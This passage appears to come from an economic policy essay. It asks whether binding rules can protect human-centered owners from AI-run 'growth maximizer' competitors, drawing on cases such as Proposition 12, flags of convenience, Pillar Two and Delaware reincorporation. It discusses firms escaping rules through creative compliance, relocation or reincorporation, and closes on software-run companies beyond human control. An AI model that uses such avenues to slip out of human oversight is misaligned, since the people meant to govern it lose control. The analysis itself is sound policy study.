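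With plant size and region held at their averages, regulation was associated with lower profits in industries without unions and higher profits in the most heavily unionized ones. The estimated return on assets was 12.8 percent higher in the most unionized industry than in the least unionized. Plant size had a much weaker effect on profits, and the advantage of larger plants stopped growing at about 205 employees.

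The union result is close to what the argument in premises predicts, since employers who already bore a cost gained when the law imposed it on their competitors. But it is far from a clean test. The data describe whole industries, and Bartel and Thomas consider their profit figures inferior to their wage figures. They also cannot separate cheap compliance from lenient enforcement, and inspectors did concentrate on non-union firms. And the unionized employers had safer plants because their workers insisted on them, whether or not the owners cared.

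Firms in the Northeast and Midwest gained on firms in the South and West, even though their plants were older and smaller and evenly enforced rules should have cost them more. They gained because inspectors were harder on the South and West and the pollution laws set tighter standards for new plants than for old ones. An exemption for old plants puts the highest cost on whoever is building. That could slow a growth maximizer, which builds a lot, but it also lets an established maximizer run its old plants cheaply while a human-centered newcomer meets the full standard.

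### Raising rivals' costs

If regulation can leave a regulated firm richer, some firms will campaign for it without caring about its purpose. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models when this is profitable in a market with one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small firms, which take it as given. A mandatory product standard, for example, might raise the small firms' costs a great deal and the dominant firm's hardly at all. The small firms then produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm's profit rises if the price it can charge for its existing output goes up by more than its average cost.

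For small changes, the model implies:

price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *d* / (*f* × *s*))

Here *f* is the small firms' share of the market. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy *d* percent less and small firms offer *s* percent more. Suppose that *f* is 0.4, *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, and that a standard adds $4 to the small firms' marginal cost and $1 to the dominant firm's average cost. The price rises by $1.78, so the dominant firm earns 78 cents more on each unit. If *d* were 2, meaning customers were more willing to go without the product, the price would rise by only 67 cents and the dominant firm would earn 33 cents less on each unit.

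A firm can profit at once by raising its competitors' costs, even if they all stay in business, whereas driving them out with low prices means losing money first and hoping to recover it later. Salop and Scheffman mention the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of an American antitrust case, which found that an industry-wide wage agreement cost small firms more than the dominant ones because the small firms relied more on labor. They add that a whole industry can gain from a cost that falls equally on every member if it is hard for new firms to enter and for buyers to do without the product. Unanimous industry support for a rule can therefore be a sign that it will hurt customers.

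A human-centered owner who asks for a binding rule is also trying to raise its rivals' costs, so Salop and Scheffman's theory partly explains how common rules work as a remedy.

Support for a rule is therefore poor evidence of motive, as the mixed interests behind the Staffordshire petition suggest. Critics accuse leading AI firms that ask for regulation of seeking their own advantage. But a law can be good even if some of its supporters had bad motives. Limits on child labor protect children even if some sponsors hoped to bankrupt their competitors. Bartel and Thomas, who use the word "predation" in their title, concede that the charge is incomplete until someone weighs the rules' benefits to society against their costs.

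The danger is greater when the firm sponsoring the law is itself a growth maximizer. If a large maximizer can comply with a review law by adding a few compliance staff, while a smaller human-centered competitor struggles to pay for the paperwork, the law widens the gap it was meant to close. To judge a sponsor's values, a legislator could look at what the firm did before anyone required it, since years of careful, unprofitable review are better evidence than a letter of support.

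### The letter and the spirit

Competitors can also respond to the same rule in different ways and all claim to have obeyed it. McBarnet (2001), in *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, uses the term *creative compliance* for meeting the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Unlike a tax cheat, who hides income, a creative complier acts openly and can say that everything is perfectly legal.

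In the 1980s British companies did this with a device called the orphan subsidiary. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. It defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent would set up a company with two equal classes of shares, keep one and give the other to its bank. Each appointed half of the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The new company met neither part of the definition, so the parent could keep its debts out of the parent's accounts while still winning every board vote.

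Drafting a rule more precisely often just leads people to avoid it in a different way. When British employers avoided payroll contributions by paying bonuses in shares, the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognized exchange, and some employers then paid bonuses in fine wine.

McBarnet traces creative compliance partly to the nature of law, since no law can be written to cover every case, and partly to an attitude that treats law as material to work on. A growth maximizer naturally has this attitude, because it wants the cheapest conduct that the rule's wording allows. An owner who shares the value behind the rule also spends money to serve its purpose, and would have done so without the rule. How much the maximizer saves therefore depends on how much more the purpose requires than the wording does.

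*Constructing Compliance*, a study of tax law, questions whether the letter and spirit of a rule are so easy to separate. The distinction assumes that everyone agrees on what a rule requires, and often they do not. Two honest owners might disagree about whether reading only a summary of a file counts as reviewing it. Still, in some cases no plausible reading of "review" fits what a firm did.

### A reviewer with seconds per case

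American insurance laws require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica that the insurer Cigna used an algorithm to flag claims and had its doctors sign off on the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. According to company documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

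Cigna rejects this account. Its spokesperson called the system a simple tool for speeding up payments to doctors, according to Becker's report *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. In 2025 a federal judge let part of a lawsuit by policyholders go ahead, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*. That ruling did not decide whether the policyholders' claims were true.

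Whatever the courts decide, a nominal review can take very little time. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours of doctors' time. If doctors at a human-centered insurer spent five minutes on each of the same number of claims, they would need 25,000 hours, or 250 times as many. If careful review reduced this insurer's growth by 2.5 percentage points a year, and the loss was proportional to doctors' time, its rival would lose only 0.01 points. A law that required only that a doctor review every denial would therefore barely reduce the careful insurer's disadvantage.

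A legislator could require at least five minutes per file. The rival might then pay doctors to sit in front of open files without reading them. This would still reduce the careful insurer's disadvantage, because both firms would pay for the time, but patients would gain nothing. More likely, the rival would have each doctor open fifty files at once to avoid paying for most of that time.

### Outcomes, thresholds and purposes

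Regulators can avoid some of this by setting a standard for results and leaving the method to the firm. For example, independent doctors could re-examine a random sample of each insurer's denials, and the regulator could fine the insurer if more than 2 percent of them were wrong. An insurer that used one-second reviews would then avoid fines only if its algorithm was nearly always right.

Outcome standards need a measurable result. Johnson and colleagues contrast vehicle emissions, where regulators can set such standards, with privacy, where compliance has many aspects and outsiders often cannot see it. A convenient measure may also mislead. If the regulator counted only successful appeals, an insurer whose patients rarely appeal would look good. And a growth maximizer could meet the 2 percent limit with an accurate AI and no doctors. Patients who want correct decisions would have little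 to complain of, but an owner who believes that a person should make those decisions would still have to pay for doctors, an expense its rival would avoid.

Size thresholds address a different problem, which is that a rule's fixed cost could close a small firm. The factory law of 1867, for example, covered factories with fifty or more workers. But firms may stay small to avoid the duties that come with growth. Trebbi and colleagues cite research, much of it on Europe, that finds too many firms below an efficient size and too few in the middle. A threshold also exempts small growth maximizers. A firm that keeps growing will eventually cross the threshold, unless its owners split the business into several companies that each stay below it.

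Governments have tried to prevent creative compliance with clauses that put a law's purpose above its wording. Australia has a general anti-avoidance rule for taxes, and British company law requires accounts to give "a true and fair view", even if that means departing from a specific rule. Under a similar clause, a court could find that a one-second review does not satisfy a rule requiring review.

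McBarnet found that such clauses tend to become narrower in practice. Firms ask for guidance on what the principle means, then treat the guidance as a new set of rules to work around. They use judges' reasons in the same way. In a leading British tax case, the judges remarked that a chain of artificial deals had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Later schemes had a documented business purpose and a longer timetable. When Parliament replaced the definition that had allowed orphan subsidiaries with a broad test of actual control, companies formed 50-50 joint ventures and argued that neither partner was in control.

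Officials also hesitate to use these powers. The panel that enforced British accounting rules could invoke the true and fair requirement against creative compliance from 1991 but had not done so by 2001. It risked losing in court, which could encourage imitators, or facing the complaint that vague powers let officials decide after the event what the law was. That complaint has some force for human-centered owners too, since a firm anxious to obey will probably read a vague clause strictly and spend more on complying than a firm willing to risk breaking the rule.

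Vagueness can still deter. David Tweedie, who chaired the body that wrote the British accounting standards, compared it to "a cross-eyed javelin thrower", who may not win but keeps the crowd on the edge of its seats. McBarnet doubts that this is enough, and concludes that attitudes to the law have to change along with the law. Ordinary companies might respond to an appeal to respect a law's purpose, but a growth maximizer would not, because it won't give up any growth to do so.

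## Can a competitor escape by moving its production?

A growth maximizer that finds even creative compliance too expensive can move production somewhere with lighter rules. Whether the move is profitable depends on how much the lighter rules would save, what moving would cost, and whether the firm could still sell to customers in the place it left.

In the formula for the residual disadvantage, *m* is the yearly cost of moving. New buildings, untrained staff and longer transport routes add to it, and some activities can hardly move at all. A hospital, for example, has to be near its patients. But much of the cost comes only once, while the saving recurs every year. Suppose that moving costs a firm 10 percent of its resources and frees it from a rule that would have taken 2.5 points a year off its growth. After a little over four years, the firm is as large as it would have been had it stayed.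 From then on it is ahead, so a patient maximizer will pay a lot to move.

Production can also shift abroad without any firm moving. If producers under the strict rule shrink and their foreign competitors expand, each country's share of production changes as it would if factories had moved abroad, but the foreign firms have no moving costs to recover.

Whether a firm can keep its customers after moving production depends on what the rule covers. If the rule covers only production within a territory, the firm can leave and still sell there. A *market-access rule* covers everything sold or used in a territory, wherever it comes from, so a firm can escape it only by giving up its customers there. Britain and California have both tried to stop farmers from keeping pregnant pigs in very small enclosures. Britain regulated only its own farms, while California also regulated what its shops could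 sell.

### The British ban on sow stalls

A sow stall is a metal enclosure so narrow that the pregnant sow inside it cannot turn around. Some farms tied their sows with tethers instead. Britain legislated in 1991 to ban both from January 1, 1999. According to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, the government had estimated the total cost to farmers at about £9 million. The estimate was this low partly because farmers would have had to replace many of the stalls anyway. Less than nine months before the ban took effect, a minister told the Commons that the government had not assessed how the ban would affect competitiveness (Hansard, 1998). He thought the ban gave British farmers a chance to advertise their high welfare standards.

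Most of their competitors had much longer to adapt. The European Union allowed tethers until 2006 and stalls until 2013, and after that it still let farmers use stalls for the first four weeks after mating.

The £9 million was almost certainly far too low. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *The English pig industry* (2009) cites a trade magazine's estimate of £323 million and an advisory council's estimate of £400 to £700 in capital costs per sow. If all of the country's 780,000 breeding sows had needed new housing, the total would have been £312 million to £546 million by the council's figures. One farmer told the committee that she had spent £400,000 on her farm.

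The number of pigs in the UK then fell by 38 percent between June 1998 and June 2003, from 8.1 million to 5.0 million, according to Hansard (2003). The Commons committee found that imports, mainly from Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany, had filled the gap. The UK produced 84 percent of the pig meat it ate in 1998, but ten years later it imported more than half.

The ban on stalls applied to every British pig farmer, so none could gain an advantage over the others by continuing to use stalls. But Parliament could not bind foreign farmers, and British farmers lost business to them.

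### How much of the decline did the ban cause?

Timing alone is not enough to answer this, because British pig farmers had several other problems at about the same time. World pig prices slumped in 1998, and even the most efficient British farms reportedly lost money. Swine fever broke out in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001. Both closed export markets and stopped farmers from moving their animals, and the resulting overcrowding probably helped a wasting disease spread among young pigs. Sterling had risen steeply against other European currencies from 1996, which made imports cheaper. The herd was also at a high point in the industry's usual cycle in the late 1990s, so it would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway.

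Production costs are more informative than dates. In 2006 a kilogram of pig meat cost 108.2 pence to produce in the UK and 91.3 pence in Denmark, a difference of 16.9 pence. The Commons committee heard several estimates of how much the ban added to UK costs. The British Pig Executive, which farmers and processors fund through a levy, put it at 6.4 pence per kilogram. Compassion in World Farming, a campaign group, put it at 2 pence, and the RSPCA, an animal charity, argued that there was no extra running cost once farmers had paid for the new housing. On these figures, the ban accounts for between 0 and 38 percent of the difference.

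The higher estimates have some support from abroad. The Pig Executive's Danish sources reported that meeting British welfare standards cost Danish farmers an extra 5 to 6 pence per kilogram. But Sweden had stricter rules than Britain in many areas and still produced pigs slightly more cheaply. British farms were also less productive, weaning 21.4 piglets per sow each year compared with 25.9 in Denmark. Some of that difference may be due to the ban, since the industry reported smaller litters in group housing.

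Feed prices later did more damage. In 2007 farmers received about £1.10 for a kilogram that cost them £1.44 to produce, a loss of 34 pence, which is over five times the highest estimate of the ban's running cost.

The committee concluded that the early ban was "a significant factor in driving many farms out of business". The evidence supports that judgment, particularly for farms that had borrowed for new buildings just before prices collapsed, but it doesn't support blaming the ban for the whole decline. Defra, the ministry responsible for farming, had never analyzed how much the ban was then adding to production costs, so nobody in government could say how much of the decline the ban had caused.

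### What would have protected British farmers?

The government could have paid for the new housing. According to the British Pig Executive, Ireland was covering 40 percent of its farmers' conversion costs and France up to 20 percent, both with a limit per farm. British ministers could not confirm those figures and said they did not favor using taxpayers' money for such schemes. In 2000 they had offered pig farmers a £37 million restructuring scheme, but part of that money went to people who agreed to stop producing pigs.

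British farmers could also have waited for the 2013 EU ban to equalize costs. The Commons committee doubted that the ban would put them on equal terms with competitors, who had already had a decade of cheaper production and some of whom were getting help with the conversion. The share equation supports this doubt, because equal costs keep market shares where they are when the costs become equal. By then British farmers had lost much of their market, and to win it back they would need a period of lower costs than their rivals.

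A ban on imports of pork produced using stalls would have dealt with the problem more directly, but Defra believed that World Trade Organization rules did not allow one. Some British retailers used contracts to require farmers in Denmark and elsewhere to raise pigs for the British market to British standards. These contracts acted as a private market-access rule, but they covered only the meat that those retailers chose to buy on those terms.

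Moving production also matters for the pigs. If a sow leaves a stall in Yorkshire and a Dutch farmer adds a stall to meet British demand, the law has only moved the cruelty. In March 2020 the farming minister, Victoria Prentis, gave this reason for not banning farrowing crates, which confine a sow while she gives birth and nurses. She did not want to repeat the mistakes of 1999 and risk "outsourcing" the problem, according to *Defra Minister delivers reassuring message on farrowing crates during Commons debate* (Driver, 2020), a report for the National Pig Association. The association represents farmers who would have to pay for a ban, but people who care about the animals have the same reason to worry about where the pork comes from.

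### California's Proposition 12

In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans sales in the state of whole pork from pigs born to sows that could not lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around freely. The ban applies wherever the sow lived. California imports almost all of its pork, so a British-style ban on sow stalls within the state would have helped very few animals.

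Two farm organizations sued, arguing that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly obstruct this trade even when Congress has not acted, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The US Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The farm organizations had conceded that Proposition 12 put the same burdens on producers inside and outside California. The Court held that a state may ban the sale of a product if it does not set out to favor its own businesses, and that a law is not invalid merely because it affects how people work elsewhere.

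The justices were less united on how to treat a law that is even-handed but very costly to outsiders. Four of the five in the majority thought the farm organizations had not shown a substantial burden on trade between states. The fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, thought they had, but that judges cannot weigh money against a moral benefit. The other four justices dissented in part. A future state law with heavier costs might therefore fare worse. Congress can also still override Proposition 12.

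The lawsuits delayed the law's effects. Sumner and Lee (2024), in *The Regulatory Path of Proposition 12 From the 2018 Vote*, explain that many farms put off large investments until the courts had settled the matter. California did not fully enforce the pork rules until January 1, 2024, more than five years after the vote.

### Who paid for it, and who gained

*Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares supermarket prices in California with those in the rest of the country, excluding Massachusetts, which has a similar law. Before the transition, the pork the law covers was 0.6 percent cheaper in California than elsewhere. In the two years after full enforcement, it was 14.2 percent more expensive. Loins went from 2 percent cheaper to almost 30 percent more expensive. Sausage, which the law exempts, was 8.6 percent more expensive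 in California both before and after, so a general rise in California's food prices is unlikely to have caused the increase.

Californians also bought less pork, and their share of the country's pork purchases fell from 8.5 to 7.1 percent. Their share of sausage purchases also fell, from 7.4 to 7.0 percent, so a small part of the drop in pork purchases may be unrelated to the law.

Over about two years, shoppers in California and Massachusetts paid an extra $403 million for pork. Lwin and colleagues estimate that farmers received 30 percent of this, meatpackers kept 16 percent, and the remaining 54 percent was added between the packing plant and the checkout. The farmers' share was about $10 per pig, and they had to pay for the extra space out of that.

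A farmer who already gave sows room to move is better off under a rule like this than British farmers were after 1999. *If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market* (Moynihan, 2026) reports that Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who co-founded a group that defends the law, gets about 5 percent more for the pigs he sells in California than elsewhere. Rivals cannot undercut him there with cheaper pork from stalls, so the values tax he pays on those pigs is smaller than it was, and may be gone.

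His rivals have not had to change much, though. Pork labeled as meeting the standard made up 3.4 percent of reported wholesale volume before the transition and 5.3 percent afterward. California and Massachusetts together account for about 6 percent of the American pork market, according to *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a fact sheet from Animal Wellness Action and the Center for Humane Economy, which campaign for such laws. The fact sheet also reports that Tyson and Seaboard, which had supported overturning Proposition 12, now supply California with pork. A large company can set aside some farms for California and keep producing as before for everyone else, and the wholesale figures suggest that most of the industry did so.

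### Attempts to override the law

Opponents who lost in court turned to Congress. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that included the Save Our Bacon Act, a provision to cancel California's rule for pork from other states. The Senate's draft left the provision out. In June John Boozman, chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee, was still very optimistic that it would pass that year (Miller, 2026, *Daybreak Friday, June 26*). On December 6 negotiators from both chambers released a joint text without it. *House, Senate release farm bill deal* (Zajkowski, 2026) attributes the omission partly to expensive campaigns by animal-rights activists and independent livestock producers. As of December 7 neither chamber had voted on the deal.

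According to Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026), this was the fifth federal attempt to override such state laws that had failed since 2008. The organization, which campaigned against the provision, reports that more than 5,300 farmers and producers also opposed it. Some, like Maxwell, would have lost the higher price that buyers in California pay. If a market-access rule lasts long enough for producers to invest in meeting it, some of them can therefore come to defend it.

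### Bank lending

Pig farms are expensive to move, but a bank can lend abroad without moving any buildings. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries, they calculated the annual growth in banks' foreign claims, such as loans and securities, and tested whether differences in regulation predicted it after allowing for economic and legal differences.

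Banks' claims on a foreign country grew faster when their home country had stricter capital requirements and more restrictions on what banks could do, and when the foreign country had fewer restrictions. The same pattern appeared among 301 large banks, which were more likely to open a branch or subsidiary in a country with lighter rules than their own.

International banks' foreign claims grew from about $1 trillion in 1987 to $34 trillion in 2007. Regulation explains only part of that increase, since trade and investment also grew. The average growth for a pair of countries in the study was a modest 2.9 percent a year.

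Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government may loosen or tighten its rules in response to money flowing in or out. Houston and colleagues acknowledge this, but their main results held up when they checked whether changes in regulation predicted changes in lending and used several other statistical methods to rule out alternative explanations. Later research found similar patterns. *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (Temesvary, 2023) found that from 2003 to 2013 American banks were more likely to enter countries with laxer capital and disclosure requirements. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) found that banks buying foreign banks tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than the banks they bought. Karolyi has since written that regulatory arbitrage need not always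 be a cause for concern. A well-supervised bank might, for example, improve the one it buys.

Light regulation alone did not attract much money. Houston and colleagues found that differences in regulation had a much stronger effect when the receiving country had an advanced economy and strong legal protection for owners and lenders. A growth maximizer would probably choose similarly, because it needs courts that enforce its contracts and a government that won't seize its equipment. If so, the states that most need to join a common rule are those with both light regulation and good government, a smaller group than all states with light regulation.

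### When a market-access rule works

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term *Brussels effect* in 2012 to describe how the European Union's rules spread to companies around the world without any treaty. Companies adopt the rules to keep selling in Europe, and often apply them everywhere because following one standard is cheaper than following two. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies must find it difficult or expensive to keep separate standards for separate markets.

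Bradford's condition that the target of a rule can't easily leave helps explain why pork sales are easier to regulate than bank lending. California's forty million residents won't move away to get cheaper pork, so a company that wants to sell to them has to meet the state's standard. But capital can leave, so a strict rule on lending may just send it elsewhere.

Proposition 12 meets most of these conditions but not the one about separate standards. Companies can keep two kinds of pig farm and label the meat accordingly, so the law changed the pork sold in California but not how most American farms work. Software companies can often do something similar by switching a feature on in one country and off in another, though they usually want to maintain a single version. The EU's AI Act also relies on market access, and how far companies will apply its requirements outside Europe depends partly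 on how much it costs them to maintain separate versions.

A market-access rule also works only if somebody can trace the conduct it regulates. A pork chop looks the same whether or not the sow could turn around, so California depends on certification and on companies keeping compliant meat separate from the farm to the shop. Inspectors can at least visit the farm and measure the pen. They would find it much harder to check whether people at a foreign company had seriously reviewed its AI's decisions, because the product would show no sign of it and they would have to rely on records the company had written itself.

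### Business outside the market

Even a well-enforced market-access rule reaches only the part of a growth maximizer's business that depends on the market. If the maximizer can keep separate operations, the rule reduces its growth by roughly the reduction from full compliance multiplied by the fraction of its business inside the strict territory. In the earlier example, the human-centered owner's values take 3 points off its annual growth, and full compliance would take 2.5 points off the growth of a maximizer that was no better at complying. If the strict territory buys 60 percent of the maximizer's output, the maximizer loses 1.5 points, which halves the human-centered owner's disadvantage. If the territory buys 6 percent, as California and Massachusetts do with pork, the maximizer loses 0.15 points, and its lead doubles in about 24 years, compared with 23 under no rule.

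A competitor that cannot keep separate operations has to choose between complying everywhere and leaving the strict territory's market. Leaving can't reduce its growth by more than access to that market added. If access adds 1 point a year and complying would subtract 2.5, the competitor will leave, and the human-centered owner's disadvantage will shrink only from 3 points to 2.

Access to customers may matter little to some maximizers. An owner whose AI runs mines, power stations and factories, and uses most of their output to build more of them, has little to sell to the public. Such an owner can buy materials in one lenient country and invest in another, so a rule about what shops may stock would hardly affect them. Governments would have to control what the owner can buy as well as what they can sell.

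A market-access rule protects a human-centered owner from cheaper competitors at home, but not in the countries it exports to. There, it still pays for its values and its competitors do not. The rule therefore removes little of the values tax for an owner that sells mainly abroad.

The strict territory's influence may also shrink over time. Suppose it makes up 30 percent of the world economy and accepts slower growth for the sake of its values, growing at 8 percent a year while the rest of the world grows at 10 percent. After fifty years it makes up about 15 percent, and a maximizer has half as much reason to keep access to it. A government that plans to use its market to bind outsiders therefore has more leverage now than it will have later.

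## Can a competitor escape by changing only its legal home?

A firm that wants lighter rules can sometimes get them just by filing papers, without moving its factories or giving up its customers. A ship can sail the same route under a different flag, a multinational can book its profits in a subsidiary with hardly any staff, and a firm in California can swap its Delaware charter for a Texas one without moving its offices.

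Escapes like these can be very cheap. Suppose a rule would reduce a growth maximizer's growth by 2.5 points a year, but the maximizer can avoid the rule by registering elsewhere, with fees that reduce its growth by only 0.05 points. A human-centered owner whose values reduce its growth by 3 points a year would then still grow 2.95 points slower than the maximizer, compared with 3 points slower if there were no rule.

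Governments can respond by tying the rule to something a competitor can't move with paperwork, such as a port or a place of business. They have done this fairly thoroughly for ships and, with one large exception, for taxes. They have done it much less for company law.

### Ships under foreign flags

A merchant ship takes its nationality from the country that registers it. This country, the flag state, sets many of the safety and labor rules on board and is supposed to enforce them. Most of the leading registries are open, meaning they accept foreign-owned ships with few nationality requirements, as *UNCTAD: The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* explains. Critics call these *flags of convenience* because an owner can pick one for its low fees or light supervision.

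At the start of 2026, the three largest ship registries were Liberia (447 million deadweight tons, a measure of carrying capacity), Panama (350 million) and the Marshall Islands (318 million), according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) puts their combined share of world tonnage at 45.1 percent. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the combined share of the ten largest open registries at 55 percent.

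An owner can't reliably escape a safety rule by registering a ship under a new flag, because flag states aren't the only enforcers. A ship has to enter ports to earn money, and the country it visits can inspect it whatever flag it flies. Inspectors check foreign ships against international conventions and can detain an unsafe one until the owner repairs it. Port authorities also pool their results through regional groups. One group, formed under an agreement made in Paris, covers Europe and the North Atlantic, and another, formed under a Tokyo agreement, covers Asia and the Pacific. Both rank flags on white, grey and black lists, and a ship with a badly ranked flag can expect more inspections.

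A lax flag can therefore delay an owner's ships in port, which gives registries a reason to compete on reputation as well as price. The Maritime Executive reports that growth is concentrated in the most trusted flags, which offer predictable fees and a place on the white list. The International Chamber of Shipping rates flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection records and the conventions they have ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama) had at most one poor mark each. The big open registries are therefore far from lawless, although the Chamber represents shipowners and its criteria may be generous. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, also notes that Panama was on the Paris group's grey list but the Tokyo group's white list.

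Port inspection equalizes costs only up to the international standard. It doesn't help an owner who pays crews well above the minimum compete with a rival that pays only the minimum, because inspectors can't require the rival to pay more.

Some owners avoid even that standard. A "shadow fleet" of tankers carries oil from countries such as Iran despite government restrictions, often while hiding who owns the ships. Such a ship may change flags every few months, or claim the flag of a country that never registered it. Flag-hopping and the shadow fleet both surged as sanctions and regulations tightened, according to *UNCTAD: The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*. Panama has been removing such ships from its register and setting age limits, and Lloyd's List reports that Panama's fleet shrank by 1.9 percent. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping,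 is drafting guidelines on registration, partly to deal with fraud. They will not be mandatory, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

Port inspection does little about a tanker that sails only between ports where the authorities want its cargo. A false flag has drawbacks, since a ship without a real nationality has no government to protect it and foreign warships may board it, but an owner who already expects to break the law may accept them. When registries and inspectors close off the lawful ways to avoid the rules, the owners who still avoid them are mostly willing to commit fraud, and catching them depends on enforcement.

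### The global minimum tax

Multinational groups can choose where to report much of their profit without moving their laboratories, factories or customers. For example, if a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the group's patents, the other subsidiaries pay it to use them, which shifts profits from sales around the world to that country.

More than 140 jurisdictions have worked together on a remedy called Pillar Two. It sets a minimum effective tax rate of 15 percent for large groups in every jurisdiction where they operate, as Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package* describes. When a group pays less than that somewhere, a government collects the difference through a *top-up tax*, so no country has to raise its ordinary tax rate.

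Suppose a French group earns $100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 5 percent. The group pays the haven $5 million, which is $10 million short of the 15 percent minimum (ignoring an allowance for real staff and buildings). If the haven has passed a local top-up tax, it has the first claim to the missing $10 million. If it hasn't, France can collect the money under the *income inclusion rule*, which taxes a parent company on its subsidiaries' undertaxed profits. If the parent's country has not adopted that rule, other countries where the group operates can collect the money under the *undertaxed profits rule*.

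The haven can no longer save the group money by charging less than 15 percent, because another government would then collect the $10 million instead. So even a country that prefers low taxes has a selfish reason to apply the common rate and keep the revenue.

A rule on AI could copy this in principle. If a company's home country did not require human review, the countries where it operates could charge the company roughly what review would have cost. That amount would be much harder to calculate than a tax, because tax officials can start from a group's accounts, which don't show the cost of reviews that never took place.

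In January 2026 the jurisdictions agreed to a large exemption. For fiscal years starting in 2026 or later, groups with an American parent are exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, although they still owe any local top-up tax, according to EY (2026). The exemption carries out a June 2025 G7 deal. The stated reason is that US law already taxes American groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The exemption also followed the withdrawal of a proposed US retaliatory tax, RSM notes. Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their tax systems qualify, but Grant Thornton reports that the United States is the only one listed so far.

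The exemption restores part of the advantage of having the right legal home. If the group in the example were American instead of French, and the haven had no local top-up tax, nobody could collect the $10 million under Pillar Two. The group would owe only the tax due on that profit under American law, which could be more or less than $10 million. If the haven did have a local top-up tax, both groups would pay the same. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expects local top-up taxes to become the main way to enforce the minimum in most cases. How well the system still works therefore depends largely on the havens, each of which must now weigh the revenue from the tax against the American groups it might attract by not charging it.

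Companies that prepared early for the minimum tax may regret it. According to Bloomberg Government's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power*, some American multinationals treated the tax as permanent and invested in new systems, while others delayed, betting that politics would narrow or undo it. The companies that delayed saved money. A growth maximizer could make the same bet about any rule that depends on many governments continuing to agree.

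### The competition for company charters

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. Under the *internal affairs doctrine*, the law of that state governs relations among the company's directors, officers and shareholders, and courts in other states generally apply it. States charge companies for incorporating, so they have a reason to offer rules that companies like. Delaware has long been the most successful at attracting them.

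Delaware's position came into question in early 2024, when its Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that June. From January 2024 to July 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million left Delaware for other states and five moved in, according to Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. Dell, worth about $258 billion, was the largest of the twelve.

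Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt report in *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (2025) that Texas and Nevada had changed their laws to attract these companies. Both states offer looser liability rules and ways to curb shareholder lawsuits, according to Giblin's *Trading Delaware* (2026).

Delaware changed its law in 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which mainly covers deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it, such as a founder who wants the company to buy another of his businesses. Delaware's courts had been widening their review of whether such deals were fair, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). The new law protects directors and controlling shareholders from damages if an informed committee of disinterested directors, the disinterested shareholders, or in some cases both approve the deal. The Delaware Supreme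 Court upheld the law in February 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the law for the state, writes that legislators passed it amid concern that companies might leave, and that supporters stressed the need to protect the fees companies pay.

A few governments try to stop companies from choosing a lenient charter. California applies parts of its company law to some firms that incorporate elsewhere but operate mainly in the state. Under the *real seat doctrine*, several European countries have required a company to incorporate where it has its headquarters. The European Court of Justice weakened this approach in 1999, when it held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain and planned to operate only in Denmark.

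Moving its charter does little to help a competitor escape most costs of human-centered values. A firm that moves its charter from Delaware to Texas still has to follow California's labor law in its California offices. If a binding rule requires people to review certain AI decisions that affect residents, reincorporating elsewhere doesn't help a maximizer avoid it. A rule about who may control a company is much easier to escape, because it is part of company law.

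### Companies run by software

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor LoPucki warns of companies with no human in control. Such a company would be a formidable competitor to a human-centered owner, because it can act faster than a firm run by people and has nobody who needs rest or time to read its decisions. LoPucki argues that competition among jurisdictions for charters would make these companies almost impossible to forbid.

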